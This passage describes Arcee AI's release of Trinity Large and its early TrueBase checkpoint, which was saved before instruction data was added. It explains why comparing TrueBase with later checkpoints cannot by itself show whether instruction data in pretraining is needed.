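Arcee AI, an American developer, made the opposite choice with Trinity Large, a mixture-of-experts model with about 400 billion parameters. In January 2026 it released an early chat version, a base model from the end of pretraining, and an earlier checkpoint called TrueBase. Arcee saved TrueBase after 10 trillion tokens, before it lowered the learning rate or added instruction data.

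The name TrueBase reflects a change in what developers call a base model, since some base models, including Olmo 3's, have already trained on instructions before SFT. TrueBase is a large model from before that training, so it is more useful for studying what models learn from ordinary text alone.

TrueBase is the kind of unfinished checkpoint that Qi and colleagues warn about, so a low benchmark score would not show that instruction data is necessary. Comparing it with Arcee's later base model wouldn't show this either, because the later model had instruction data but also more pretraining and a lower final learning rate. A team that could afford to train a model of that size could isolate the effect of instruction data by continuing from TrueBase twice on the same schedule, once with instruction data and once without.
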